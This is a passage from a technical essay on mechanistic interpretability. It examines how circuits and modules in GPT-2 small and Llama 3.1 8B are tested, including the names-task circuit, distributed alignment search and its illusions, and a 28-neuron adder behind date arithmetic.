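Nobody has run these tests on a sorting module in a language model. The best-known attempt to test a circuit thoroughly used the names task from the previous section, in which John is the repeated name and "Mary" is the right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this task. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for the attention heads that directly affected the components they had already found. To test a direct route from a head to one of those components, they replaced the head's output along that route with its output on a sentence containing three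 unrelated names, and left its other routes unchanged.

They found 26 heads in seven classes. *Duplicate token heads* detect that John occurs twice, *inhibition heads* steer attention away from John, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues put the circuit's size at 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token, but the circuit includes 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

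The full model scored Mary above John by an average of 3.56, and the circuit did so by 0.46 less, which gives the circuit a *faithfulness* of 87%. However, the researchers left all the MLPs running, so the 26 heads alone didn't produce this result. The model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did something else had started copying the name. Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these *backup name movers* and suspect that they result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations and so trains the network to work without them. Testing only necessity would therefore have suggested that the name movers hardly matter, although they supply most of the answer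 in normal use.

Two heads, called *negative name movers*, lower the score of the name they attend to, so removing them makes the model more confident in the right answer. A drop in performance is therefore not a reliable test of whether the model uses a component.

One remedy for self-repair is to search again after each removal, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. Another is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and compare them. Wang and colleagues call a circuit *complete* if, for every subset *K* of its components,

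|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

is small. *F* is the average score, *C* the circuit and *M* the full model. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. One circuit by itself is perfectly faithful. But if we remove all of it, nothing remains of the proposed explanation, while the model continues to work. The difference is then large, so the circuit isn't complete.

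A circuit is *minimal* if it has no superfluous components. Wang and colleagues require that for every component *v* there is some set *K* of other components for which

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

is large. They include *K* so that backups can count. A backup does little while the name movers are present and a lot once they are gone.

The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads changed the score by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads to remove one at a time, making the difference between the circuit's score and the model's as large as possible, that difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did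 equally badly on this test, although it was about as faithful as the full circuit, so high faithfulness did not mean that the researchers had found everything the model uses.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing outputs, but two different algorithms can produce the same outputs. They can check the intermediate steps by testing for *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable always has the same effect on the output as changing that part.

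A simple algorithm can complete the sentence "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" using one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name. It outputs the name in the other position. John is second here, so the algorithm outputs the first name, Mary. Changing the variable to "first" would make it output the second name, John. If part of the network holds this variable, then copying that part's activations from a run on "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to" into the run on the first sentence should make the model answer "John". This is a strong prediction because the right answer to both sentences is "Mary".

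The algorithm doesn't tell the researcher where to look. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds a candidate part by training. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used it to look for a single direction that holds the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, and begin with an arbitrary direction *v* of length 1.
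2. Choose a pair of prompts, A and B, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer to B should become if the variable took its value from A.
3. Run the model on both prompts, and call the activations at the chosen place *a* and *b*. In the run on B, replace *b* with *b* + (*v* · *a* − *v* · *b*)*v*. This gives B the value that A has along *v* and leaves all other directions as they were.
4. Adjust *v* to make the predicted answer more likely, without changing the model's weights.
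5. Repeat with many pairs, then test the final direction on new ones.

For a larger subspace, the researcher trains several directions together. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. For *n* test pairs,

IIA = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[model's output after swap *i* = algorithm's output after swap *i*],

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream scored 74.8%. It could hardly have reached 100%, because Wang and colleagues had found that the inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid as well as its position. That name is John in both sentences, so it still counts against the predicted answer.

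### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted answer when swapped, so it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The signal passes through the third neuron. The first is *disconnected*, since nothing downstream takes it as input. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but its activation is always 0.

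Suppose the input is 3, so the activations are (3, 0, 3). We take the direction halfway between the first two neurons and replace the value along it with the value from a run with input 5. The first neuron is 2 higher in that run, and the swap splits this difference equally between the first and second neurons. The activations become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Swapping the third neuron would give the same output, but this swap left the third neuron unchanged. It used the variation in the disconnected first neuron to activate the dormant second neuron.

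The same can happen in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute very little to the names task. They measured how much of the right name's lead each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

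| What they swapped | Lead removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the component that later weights mostly ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

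Swapping a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the lead, while swapping the entire MLP slightly increased it. This mismatch is a warning sign that the model may not use the direction. The best check is to remove the direction's disconnected component, which has no effect on the output, and swap again. If the model really uses the direction, the result should change little. Most of the effect disappeared in the MLP but remained in the residual stream. The stricter measure, IIA, would not have been misleading here, as it was only 4.2% for the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the reduction in the lead because several components often contribute to the same task, and three that each removed half of the lead would together reliably change the answer.

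Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. (Geiger is one of the developers of DAS.)

Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for their tiny network. If its three neurons are described in a rotated basis, the "illusory" direction becomes the real one, and the original signal looks like a combination of disconnected and dormant directions. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. That makes the distinction less arbitrary for the layer 8 MLP, and independent evidence also suggested that the model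 hardly uses that MLP. Without such evidence, it would be harder to tell which description is right.

### What to put in place of the original activations

In the tiny network, the swap set the second neuron to 1, a value it never has on any real input. Many interventions also push activations outside their normal range. A network may behave strangely there, and the result is then weak evidence of how it works inside that range. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the altered activations with those from ordinary prompts. When Makelov and colleagues did this for the layer 8 MLP, they found that after the swap its output differed strongly between the two word orders in a direction that affects the answer, though it had hardly differed in that direction before.

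The choice of replacement also matters when removing a component. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, computed separately for each template. This preserved the grammar but removed the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect. An average over ordinary task examples would have kept that information, because one name occurs twice in every example.

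Even activations from real prompts can give odd results. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed circuits by substituting activations from a similar prompt with the key words changed. For the names task, replacing only the circuit's activations did more damage than replacing the whole model's. The same happened in a task where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. One possible reason is that a model whose activations all come from one prompt behaves as it would on that prompt, while a mixture of two prompts can put it in a state that neither would produce. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead. Every kind of replacement has side effects, so a result is more convincing if it holds for at least two kinds.

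### Would a random part do as well?

A part may pass these tests simply because it is large, or because almost any damage ruins the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends comparing it with same-sized random sets of components, both when removing the part and when keeping only the part.

Beating a random set of connections can be too easy a test. Khadka trained a system to find circuits in GPT-2 small and tested it on seven new tasks. The circuits contained between 480 and 1,175 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and a random set of the same size scored 0.00 on every task. But a few hundred connections chosen at random will rarely form complete paths from the prompt to the answer, so almost any working circuit would beat them. Khadka's better evidence is that removing the circuits reduced the behaviour to about zero, and that for the six tasks with published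 results, the circuits contained nearly all the components earlier researchers had named.

Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths, which makes the comparison fairer. They also varied the size of these circuits, and the circuit for the names task was significantly more faithful than random ones with 90% of the model's connections. This rules out size as the only reason the circuit works. It doesn't show that the circuit is very accurate, since a random circuit that large will usually lack something essential.

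They then set three stricter tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score. Shi and colleagues accept anything between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on a prompt tells you nothing about the full model's score on it.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

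They applied the tests to four circuits from real training and to two in small transformers that researchers had built from a known program:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting a variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
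| Names task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The repeated-sequence and Python circuits come from toy transformers, and the names and later-year circuits from GPT-2 small. A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, so a circuit passes more easily when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the tests of equivalence and independence. The failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and half of those in the later-year circuit, without much loss of faithfulness.

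The names circuit failed this test of minimality even though it had passed Wang and colleagues' version. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters after some other heads are removed, which lets backup heads pass. Shi and colleagues tested whether each connection matters while the rest of the circuit is intact, when a backup head's connections may not matter. A paper that calls a circuit "minimal" should therefore say which test it used.

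A claimed module can be compared with circuits for other tasks as well as with random circuits. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. For a claimed sorting module, the more demanding comparison would be a part of the same size that the model uses for copying or counting.

Benchmarks can show which search methods tend to find good parts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has standard tasks for circuits and for the variables that DAS looks for, and it combines faithfulness scores across tasks. MIB scores methods rather than individual circuits, so a researcher who finds a sorting module with a highly ranked method still has to test the module.

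### What an average effect proves

Most of these experiments report an average over many prompts. In their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask what such an average can prove. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish three levels of claim. An associational claim is about what goes together, as when a probe decodes a number's rank. An interventional claim is about what happens on average when a researcher changes something. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one case if something had been different.

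A successful patch of a set of components *S* establishes that

average of *p*(*y*) with *S* replaced ≠ average of *p*(*y*) in the normal model,

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y*. This is an interventional claim, and it applies to the tested prompts and the chosen replacement. Calling *S* "the mechanism" adds that the model needs *S* and that nothing else would do.

Different effects on individual prompts can produce the same average. Suppose that removing a part halves the model's average score on sorting. The part may be essential for half of the lists and irrelevant to the others, or it may contribute half of the score on every list. It may even improve the score on a few lists and lower it on most. Reporting the result for each prompt would distinguish these cases and would often show that the task scope needs narrowing.

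Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim, and that a patch can't establish it without a model of what stays fixed when *S* changes. That seems too strict for a neural network, because researchers can run the same prompt through the same weights again, which doctors can't do with a patient. If researchers state what replaces *S*, and the output doesn't depend on random sampling, a second run with the replacement shows what would have happened on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual.

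They have a stronger case about uniqueness. No matter how many patches of *S* succeed, another set of components might work equally well, as the backup name movers showed. To claim that *S* is the only mechanism, researchers have to say which alternatives they considered and rule them out. Until then, they should write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how papers word their claims. Language models, with some human checking, classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About 54% of the claims used wording that could suggest more than the method supports, and a more lenient count gave 47%. The average for papers on finding circuits was 64%. The study counted words such as "encodes" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use them to mean only that a probe can decode something. Agreement between the models' classifications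 was also only moderate. So the study is evidence that the field's language is ambiguous, not that half of its results are wrong.

### Predicting the result of an edit

A *counterfactual edit* is a change to a module whose effect on the model's output is predicted before the experiment. This is the kind of evidence vluzko had in mind, and the hardest to get by accident. An account of a module can also predict the effect of changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%,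 so the extra length was not the cause.

The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. It also supports the verbal description more than the circuit itself, because Nainani and colleagues later found that on such sentences the isolated circuit still gives the right name a much higher score than the wrong one.

Edits to the network can mislead researchers in the same way as swaps. Changing how one weight matrix responds to a single direction can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Earlier researchers had found that such edits work even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that swapping a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can also work by opening a dormant pathway. Edits of single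 facts also often fail to change the model's answers about logically related facts, as one would expect if the edits bypass whatever the model normally uses.

How the researcher arrived at the edit therefore matters. If they trained a change to the weights until the model sorted in reverse, the reversed lists would show little more than that the training worked. The edit is more convincing if the researcher works it out from an account of how the module compares numbers, then applies it without further adjustment. Merullo and colleagues did something similar when they used their knowledge of the names circuit to adjust four heads for the colour task.

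The researcher should also predict results other than the one the edit was designed to produce. A model that can sort in ascending order can presumably also sort in descending order, so an output of 9, 7, 4, 2 might mean only that the edit switched on the second ability. Asking the edited model for descending order would help to settle this. If the edit reversed the comparisons and the model uses the same module for both orders, the answer should be 2, 4, 7, 9. If the edit only switched on descending order, the answer should still be 9, 7, 4, 2.

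## Does date arithmetic in a language model meet the standard?

A 2024 study found that fairly small language models arrange weekdays and months in circles when answering questions such as "What month is six months after August?" A 2026 study found that one such model treats the month as a number, adds the offset, and turns the total back into a month, rather than doing the addition on those circles. The part that does the addition comes close to meeting the standard for a module, but date arithmetic as a whole does not.

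### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that take up more than one direction. Using sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they grouped learned directions that point roughly the same way, then plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. Few groups had an obvious shape, but in some the weekdays or the months lay on a circle in calendar order. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, and no rotation of the axes makes the two independent, so Engels and colleagues count the circle as one two-dimensional feature.

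They then gave models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven weekdays with offsets of one to seven days make 49 prompts, and twelve months with offsets of one to twelve make 144. The highest-scoring weekday or month counted as the model's answer. The numbers of right answers were as follows:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
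| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do either task. So a circle in the activations isn't evidence that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 may have learned the order of the months simply because text often lists them in order.

The two larger models failed in different ways. Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early, which looks like a slightly inaccurate calculation. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, which looks more like a default answer.

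To test whether these two models use the circles, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the starting day or month. For "Two days from Monday is", the procedure goes like this:

1. Take the five directions in which the activations at "Monday" and the other weekdays vary most. Within them, find the plane on which the weekdays best fit a circle, with day number *α* at the point (cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7)).
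2. Choose another day, such as Friday, and move the activation to the point that the formula gives for Friday.
3. Set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday remains at that token in that layer.
4. Let the model continue, and measure how far its preference shifts from "Wednesday" to "Sunday".

In the early layers, this intervention shifted the scores almost as much as replacing all the activations at that token with those from a prompt about Friday. Because of the third step, the result is good evidence that the circle alone can give the model the question's starting day. Further tests in Mistral, using points inside and outside the circle, showed that the angle encodes the day.

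The experiment does not show how the model adds. A model that looked up the answer to "Friday plus two" in a table would respond the same way, as long as it read "Friday" from the circle.

Engels and colleagues found one clue about how Mistral does the addition. They took the activations at the last token in layer 25 and subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the offset. In what remained, the answers formed a clear circle. They suggested tentatively that the late MLPs use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. But a model could find the answer by some other method and then represent it on a circle.

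### Where Llama does the addition

Feucht and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a newer version of one of these models. They found the same circles at the token for the starting month or weekday, but their evidence suggests that the model adds in a different way. They asked the model about weekdays, months and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and also gave it 10,000 plain sums.

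The first sign came from Llama's errors. If January is 1 and Monday is 1, each question has a total before any wrapping round, such as 8 + 6 = 14. Accuracy depended heavily on that total:

| Total | Weekdays | Months | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| In the third cycle | 25% | 31% | 18% |

Adding four months is the same turn around a circle whether it starts from January or November. If Llama rotated along the circle of months, passing December should make no difference. Llama is also poor at questions that ask directly for modular addition, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", and does better when the same calculation is about months.

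The first test of where the addition happens was to copy the whole residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another. At layer 15, copying from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" made Llama answer "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. So by layer 15 the last token has received the offset but not the starting day, which seems to arrive through an attention head in layer 18, just before that layer's MLP.

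They then used distributed alignment search to find small subspaces that hold the starting point, the offset and the result. They trained these separately for each task. The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for hours and plain sums, out of 4,096 in the residual stream. On new pairs of prompts, the interchange intervention accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
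|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points, as we would expect if the MLP combines the month and the offset into a result. Plain sums fit this explanation less well, because their two numbers are already partly mixed before the MLP. The search used only prompts that Llama answers correctly, so these figures don't cover its failures.

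### Swapping results between sums and months

If Llama answers questions about months by plain addition, its result for "six months after August" should be interchangeable with its result for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations from each task into the other, but only in the subspaces that hold the results.

Copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should make Llama answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps produced the predicted month about as often as Llama correctly answers ordinary month questions over the same range of totals. At least 40% of the swaps worked for each of weekdays, months and hours.

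In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an arbitrary sum should make Llama answer 14. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted total, counting cases where Llama answered 114 instead of 14, and none gave a month.

The second direction can distinguish plain addition from rotation on a circle of twelve. "Three months after June" totals 9, and "nine months after December" totals 21. Both answers are September, so a rotation would end at the same point for both. After the swap, Llama gave different numbers for totals of 9 and 21, so its activations at layer 18 still distinguish them.

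These swaps also explain some of Llama's errors. On month questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps still produced the right total, which is 30 in this example. Llama had added correctly but then failed to convert 30 to June.

The swaps between tasks are stronger evidence than the searches that found the subspaces, because each search optimized a subspace only for right answers within one task. A dormant pathway that training had opened for month questions would be unlikely to make the model answer one of them with the correct total of a sum.

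### Six circles for one total

Feucht and colleagues then asked how Llama represents a total such as 14. To look for the circles that earlier studies of plain addition had found, they trained two linear probes for every period *T* from 1 to 150. Both probes take as input the activations at the last token of a plain sum with total *n*. One predicts sin(2π*n*/*T*) and the other predicts cos(2π*n*/*T*).

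The clearest signals were at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but more diffuse signal, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because they fit a base-10 system. Although the probes were trained only on sums, they also revealed these circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

A number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T* on the circle with period *T*, leaving out full turns. For three nearby totals, this gives:

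| Period | 14 | 15 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 0° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | 180° | 144° |
| 20 | 252° | 270° | 72° |
| 50 | 100.8° | 108° | 172.8° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 54° | 86.4° |

As in plain addition, the smaller circles separate neighbours such as 14 and 15, which almost coincide on the circle of 100. The larger circles separate numbers such as 14 and 24, which share the same point on the circles of 2, 5 and 10.

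The table also suggests why Llama sometimes answered 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. Some other part of the activations must supply the hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama may not represent this digit for months and hours, because those totals are always small.

Next, they used the probes to change Llama's answers. In "four months after March", the total is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the activation to the angles for 6 should make the answer June. On average over many prompts, such changes raised the probability of the intended answer in all four tasks.

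There are three reasons for caution. The researchers had to make the new values ten times as large as the circle's normal radius, which takes the activations well outside their usual range. Most changes worked for "seven months after January", but few worked for "three months after January". The targets for months ran only from 1 to 12, so this experiment did not test how Llama converts larger totals.

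Weekdays are harder to explain. When the researchers copied results from weekday questions into sums, the totals came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They used this shift to predict the effect of copying in the other direction, and it worked reasonably well. But when they steered weekday answers with the probes, the best results came from numbering the days starting with Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

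The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, the totals from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday, and their last digits run from 0 to 6. The steering changed only the circles of 2, 5 and 10, which encode the last digit. Researchers could test this guess by also steering the circle of 20.

### The 28 neurons

The last step was to find the neurons that write the total. Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's output direction *d* lies in the subspace that holds the result:

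*ω* = (length of the part of *d* inside the subspace) / (length of *d*)

In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons, or about 0.2% of the total, scored above 0.4 for plain sums. The researchers chose this cut-off by eye. The same cut-off gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these are among the 28 except one of the neurons for hours.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the six periods. A neuron with period 5, for example, responds to every fifth number and writes to the circle of 5. Its activation is the product of two factors, and in many of the neurons one factor depends on the starting hour and the other on the offset. In neuron 8887, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both conditions hold for "six hours after 15:00", and the total, 21, also leaves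 a remainder of 1.

Other neurons with the same period respond to other combinations. Each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle of 5, and the arrow is longer when the neuron is more active. Added together, the arrows point roughly to the remainder when the total is divided by 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, so they should point to 2. The arrows on the other circles give the remainders for their own periods in the same way.

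This comes closer to explaining how a language model combines two numbers into one than earlier studies of plain addition did, but it is still incomplete. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that responds to each number, while in the other 11 both factors respond to both numbers. For plain sums, both factors respond to both numbers in all 28. The researchers show that the arrows add up correctly in examples, but they don't derive from the weights that this must happen for every pair of numbers.

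Removing the neurons shows how much Llama depends on them. In the table, "only the 28" means that the researchers set every other neuron in the layer 18 MLP to zero. Offsets run up to one full cycle, and both numbers in the sums run from 1 to 100. (Llama's normal accuracy varies by a few points between the study's experiments.)

| Questions | Normal | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
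| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

### What remains of the first study

The 2026 results are consistent with the intervention by Engels and colleagues. The circle carries the starting month or weekday, and a circle of answers appears again in Llama's later layers. In between, Llama does the addition using circles unrelated to the length of a week or a year. This changes the natural interpretation of the month and weekday circles, which was that the model answers by moving along them.

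The suggestion about Mistral remains open, because Feucht and colleagues did not study that model and warn against assuming that their mechanism exists in other models. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports experiments on the months task in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In all three, changing the starting month or the offset at its own token had an effect mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer at the last token had an effect mainly in the final third. Llama's adder would produce roughly this pattern, but so could a rotation or a lookup table.

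Accuracy on these questions also depends on how researchers ask and score them. Haim and McNamee used the "calendar math" wording, considered only the model's scores for the twelve months, and found that Llama 3.1 8B got 95% right. Feucht and colleagues measured 82% for the same model with their own wording.

### Boundary

The adder has a sharper boundary than most parts that researchers have proposed. Each of its 28 neurons has three lists of 4,096 weights, for a total of about 344,000 weights, or 0.004% of the model. This small size is hard to reconcile with jonsimon's expectation that a complete module would be most of the network, even though counting neurons is stricter than counting directions.

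However, the list of neurons is probably incomplete. With only the 28 left in the MLP, most of the additional errors occurred on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers infer that they may have missed some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, Llama still got 37% of the month questions right, more than four times what guessing would give, so other neurons, in the same MLP or elsewhere, must be able to do some of the computation.

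The reported ablations leave out two comparisons. One is removing 28 random neurons from the same MLP, which would probably have little effect, since the model does well with nearly all the neurons outside the adder set to zero. The more important one is removing the adder's 28 neurons and testing the model on tasks without addition, such as naming the month of Christmas. Until someone tests this, there is evidence that the adder is necessary for good performance on sums, but no double dissociation.

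### Complexity

One doubt on Manifold was whether date arithmetic would count. The 2026 result largely avoids that problem, because the part Llama uses for dates is a general adder. Addition is one of vluzko's examples, so the adder is complex enough by that standard.

The same neurons serve four tasks and respond at regular intervals, which is evidence against a lookup table, because a table would need a separate entry for each pair of numbers. The small number of neurons does not rule out a table, which could be much smaller still. What the neurons do together can also be described briefly, as pointing to the total on each circle. The "bag of heuristics" found in earlier work on arithmetic had no such short description.

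The final step, converting the total to a month, makes the calculation *date* arithmetic. To get from 14 to February, Llama has to use the fact that a year has 12 months and then find the name of the second month. Feucht and colleagues show that this happens after layer 18 but leave the method for future work. Llama could use a rule or a list of the 35 possible totals, from 2 to 36, with their months. Its poor results on large totals would fit either a list with some entries missing or a rule that becomes unreliable.

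### Task scope

The study covers forward offsets for weekdays, months and hours. Within that range, the choice of wording makes a large difference. The researchers repeated the ablations with wordings that they had not used to find the neurons:

| Question about | Normal | Only the 28 | Without the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weekday of a deadline | 41% | 41% | 22% |
| The month of a birthday | 51% | 52% | 34% |
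| The month when a pregnant woman will give birth | 19% | 27% | 13% |
| The time of a flight | 39% | 20% | 23% |
| 24-hour time in the military | 86% | 79% | 48% |

Removing the 28 neurons hurt performance in every case, so the adder plays some part in all these wordings. But on the flight question, Llama did slightly worse with only those neurons than without them, so something else in that MLP must matter there. For deadlines and pregnancies, the adder may compute the right total, as it often did for "twenty months after October", or it may never receive the right numbers, so the low scores don't show that the adder itself fails. Copying its results from these questions into a plain sum would show which is true.

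The study doesn't cover full calendar dates, backward offsets or distances between dates. In the example on Manifold, which is to find the date two weeks after January 19th, an adder can compute 19 + 14 = 33, but the model must then subtract the 31 days of January and move on to February.

Japanese years are an example of an irregular conversion. The traditional calendar counts years from the start of an era, which usually ends when an emperor dies or abdicates. Ten years after Heisei 27 (2015) is Reiwa 7 (2025). Adding 10 to 27 gives 37, but the Heisei era ended in its 31st year, which was also the first year of Reiwa, so the model has to subtract 30 to get 7.

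Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, gave eleven models dates from the last five years of a Japanese era and asked for the date ten years later. The four models trained mainly on English text, including Llama 3.1 8B, had very low or near-zero accuracy, even for recent eras. Llama 3.1 8B was good at converting single years between the Japanese and Gregorian calendars, so its errors can't be due simply to not knowing the eras. One of the Japanese models, llm-jp-3-13b, correctly answered 99% of the questions that cross from Heisei to Reiwa.

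Several models gave impossible years such as "Heisei 37". The English-centred models were also often wrong by exactly one year, mainly because they did not account for two eras sharing a year. A working adder with a faulty conversion would produce both kinds of error, but Sasaki and colleagues looked only at the answers, so the adder's role is a guess. If Llama's 28 neurons do compute 37 for this question, then copying that result into a plain sum should make the model answer 37.

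Such failures would be a reason not to call the adder a date module, though they would not be evidence against the adder itself. On present evidence, it adds an offset to a small whole number.

### Use

The evidence that Llama uses the adder is strong, because the swaps between sums and months often gave the specific answers the researchers had predicted. The ablations also support this, but less strongly.

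For vluzko's question, the model must also be at least as capable as OPT 66B. Llama 3.1 8B has about an eighth as many parameters, but it is a later model from the same company and is very probably more capable. Confirming this would require comparing their scores on the same benchmarks. If Llama qualifies, the adder might count as one of the ten modules the question requires.

vluzko's example of a module was a set of neurons that executes its algorithm when run on its own. In all the experiments on Llama, the researchers left most of the model running. A test without the later layers seems feasible. Researchers could give the 28 neurons the activations for a month and an offset, add up their arrows, and read the total from the six circles. Feucht and colleagues plotted such arrows for a few prompts, and they pointed roughly in the right direction. Counting how often the total is right across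 all the prompts would turn these plots into a proper test. Even then, the neurons would depend on earlier layers to supply their inputs.

The other missing evidence is an edit to the module itself. The closest test so far reversed the sign of all 28 activations, which cut accuracy to 15% for months and 3% for plain sums. Reversing the signs turns every arrow by half a circle, which is the same as adding 5 on the circle of 10 but 10 on the circle of 20. No single number fits both, so the account predicts only that the answers will be wrong, as many other accounts would.

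A better edit would turn each neuron's output direction by the angle that stands for 1 on its circle, which is 180° for period 2, 72° for period 5, 36° for period 10, and so on down to 3.6° for period 100. If the account is right, every total should then be one too high. Llama should answer 15 to "6+8=", and "March" when asked which month is six months after August. The edit might not work every time, because other neurons also contribute to the total. But it would require no training, and it should also shift answers about weekdays and hours by one.

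## Have computations beyond arithmetic been isolated, and could a model's modules be counted?

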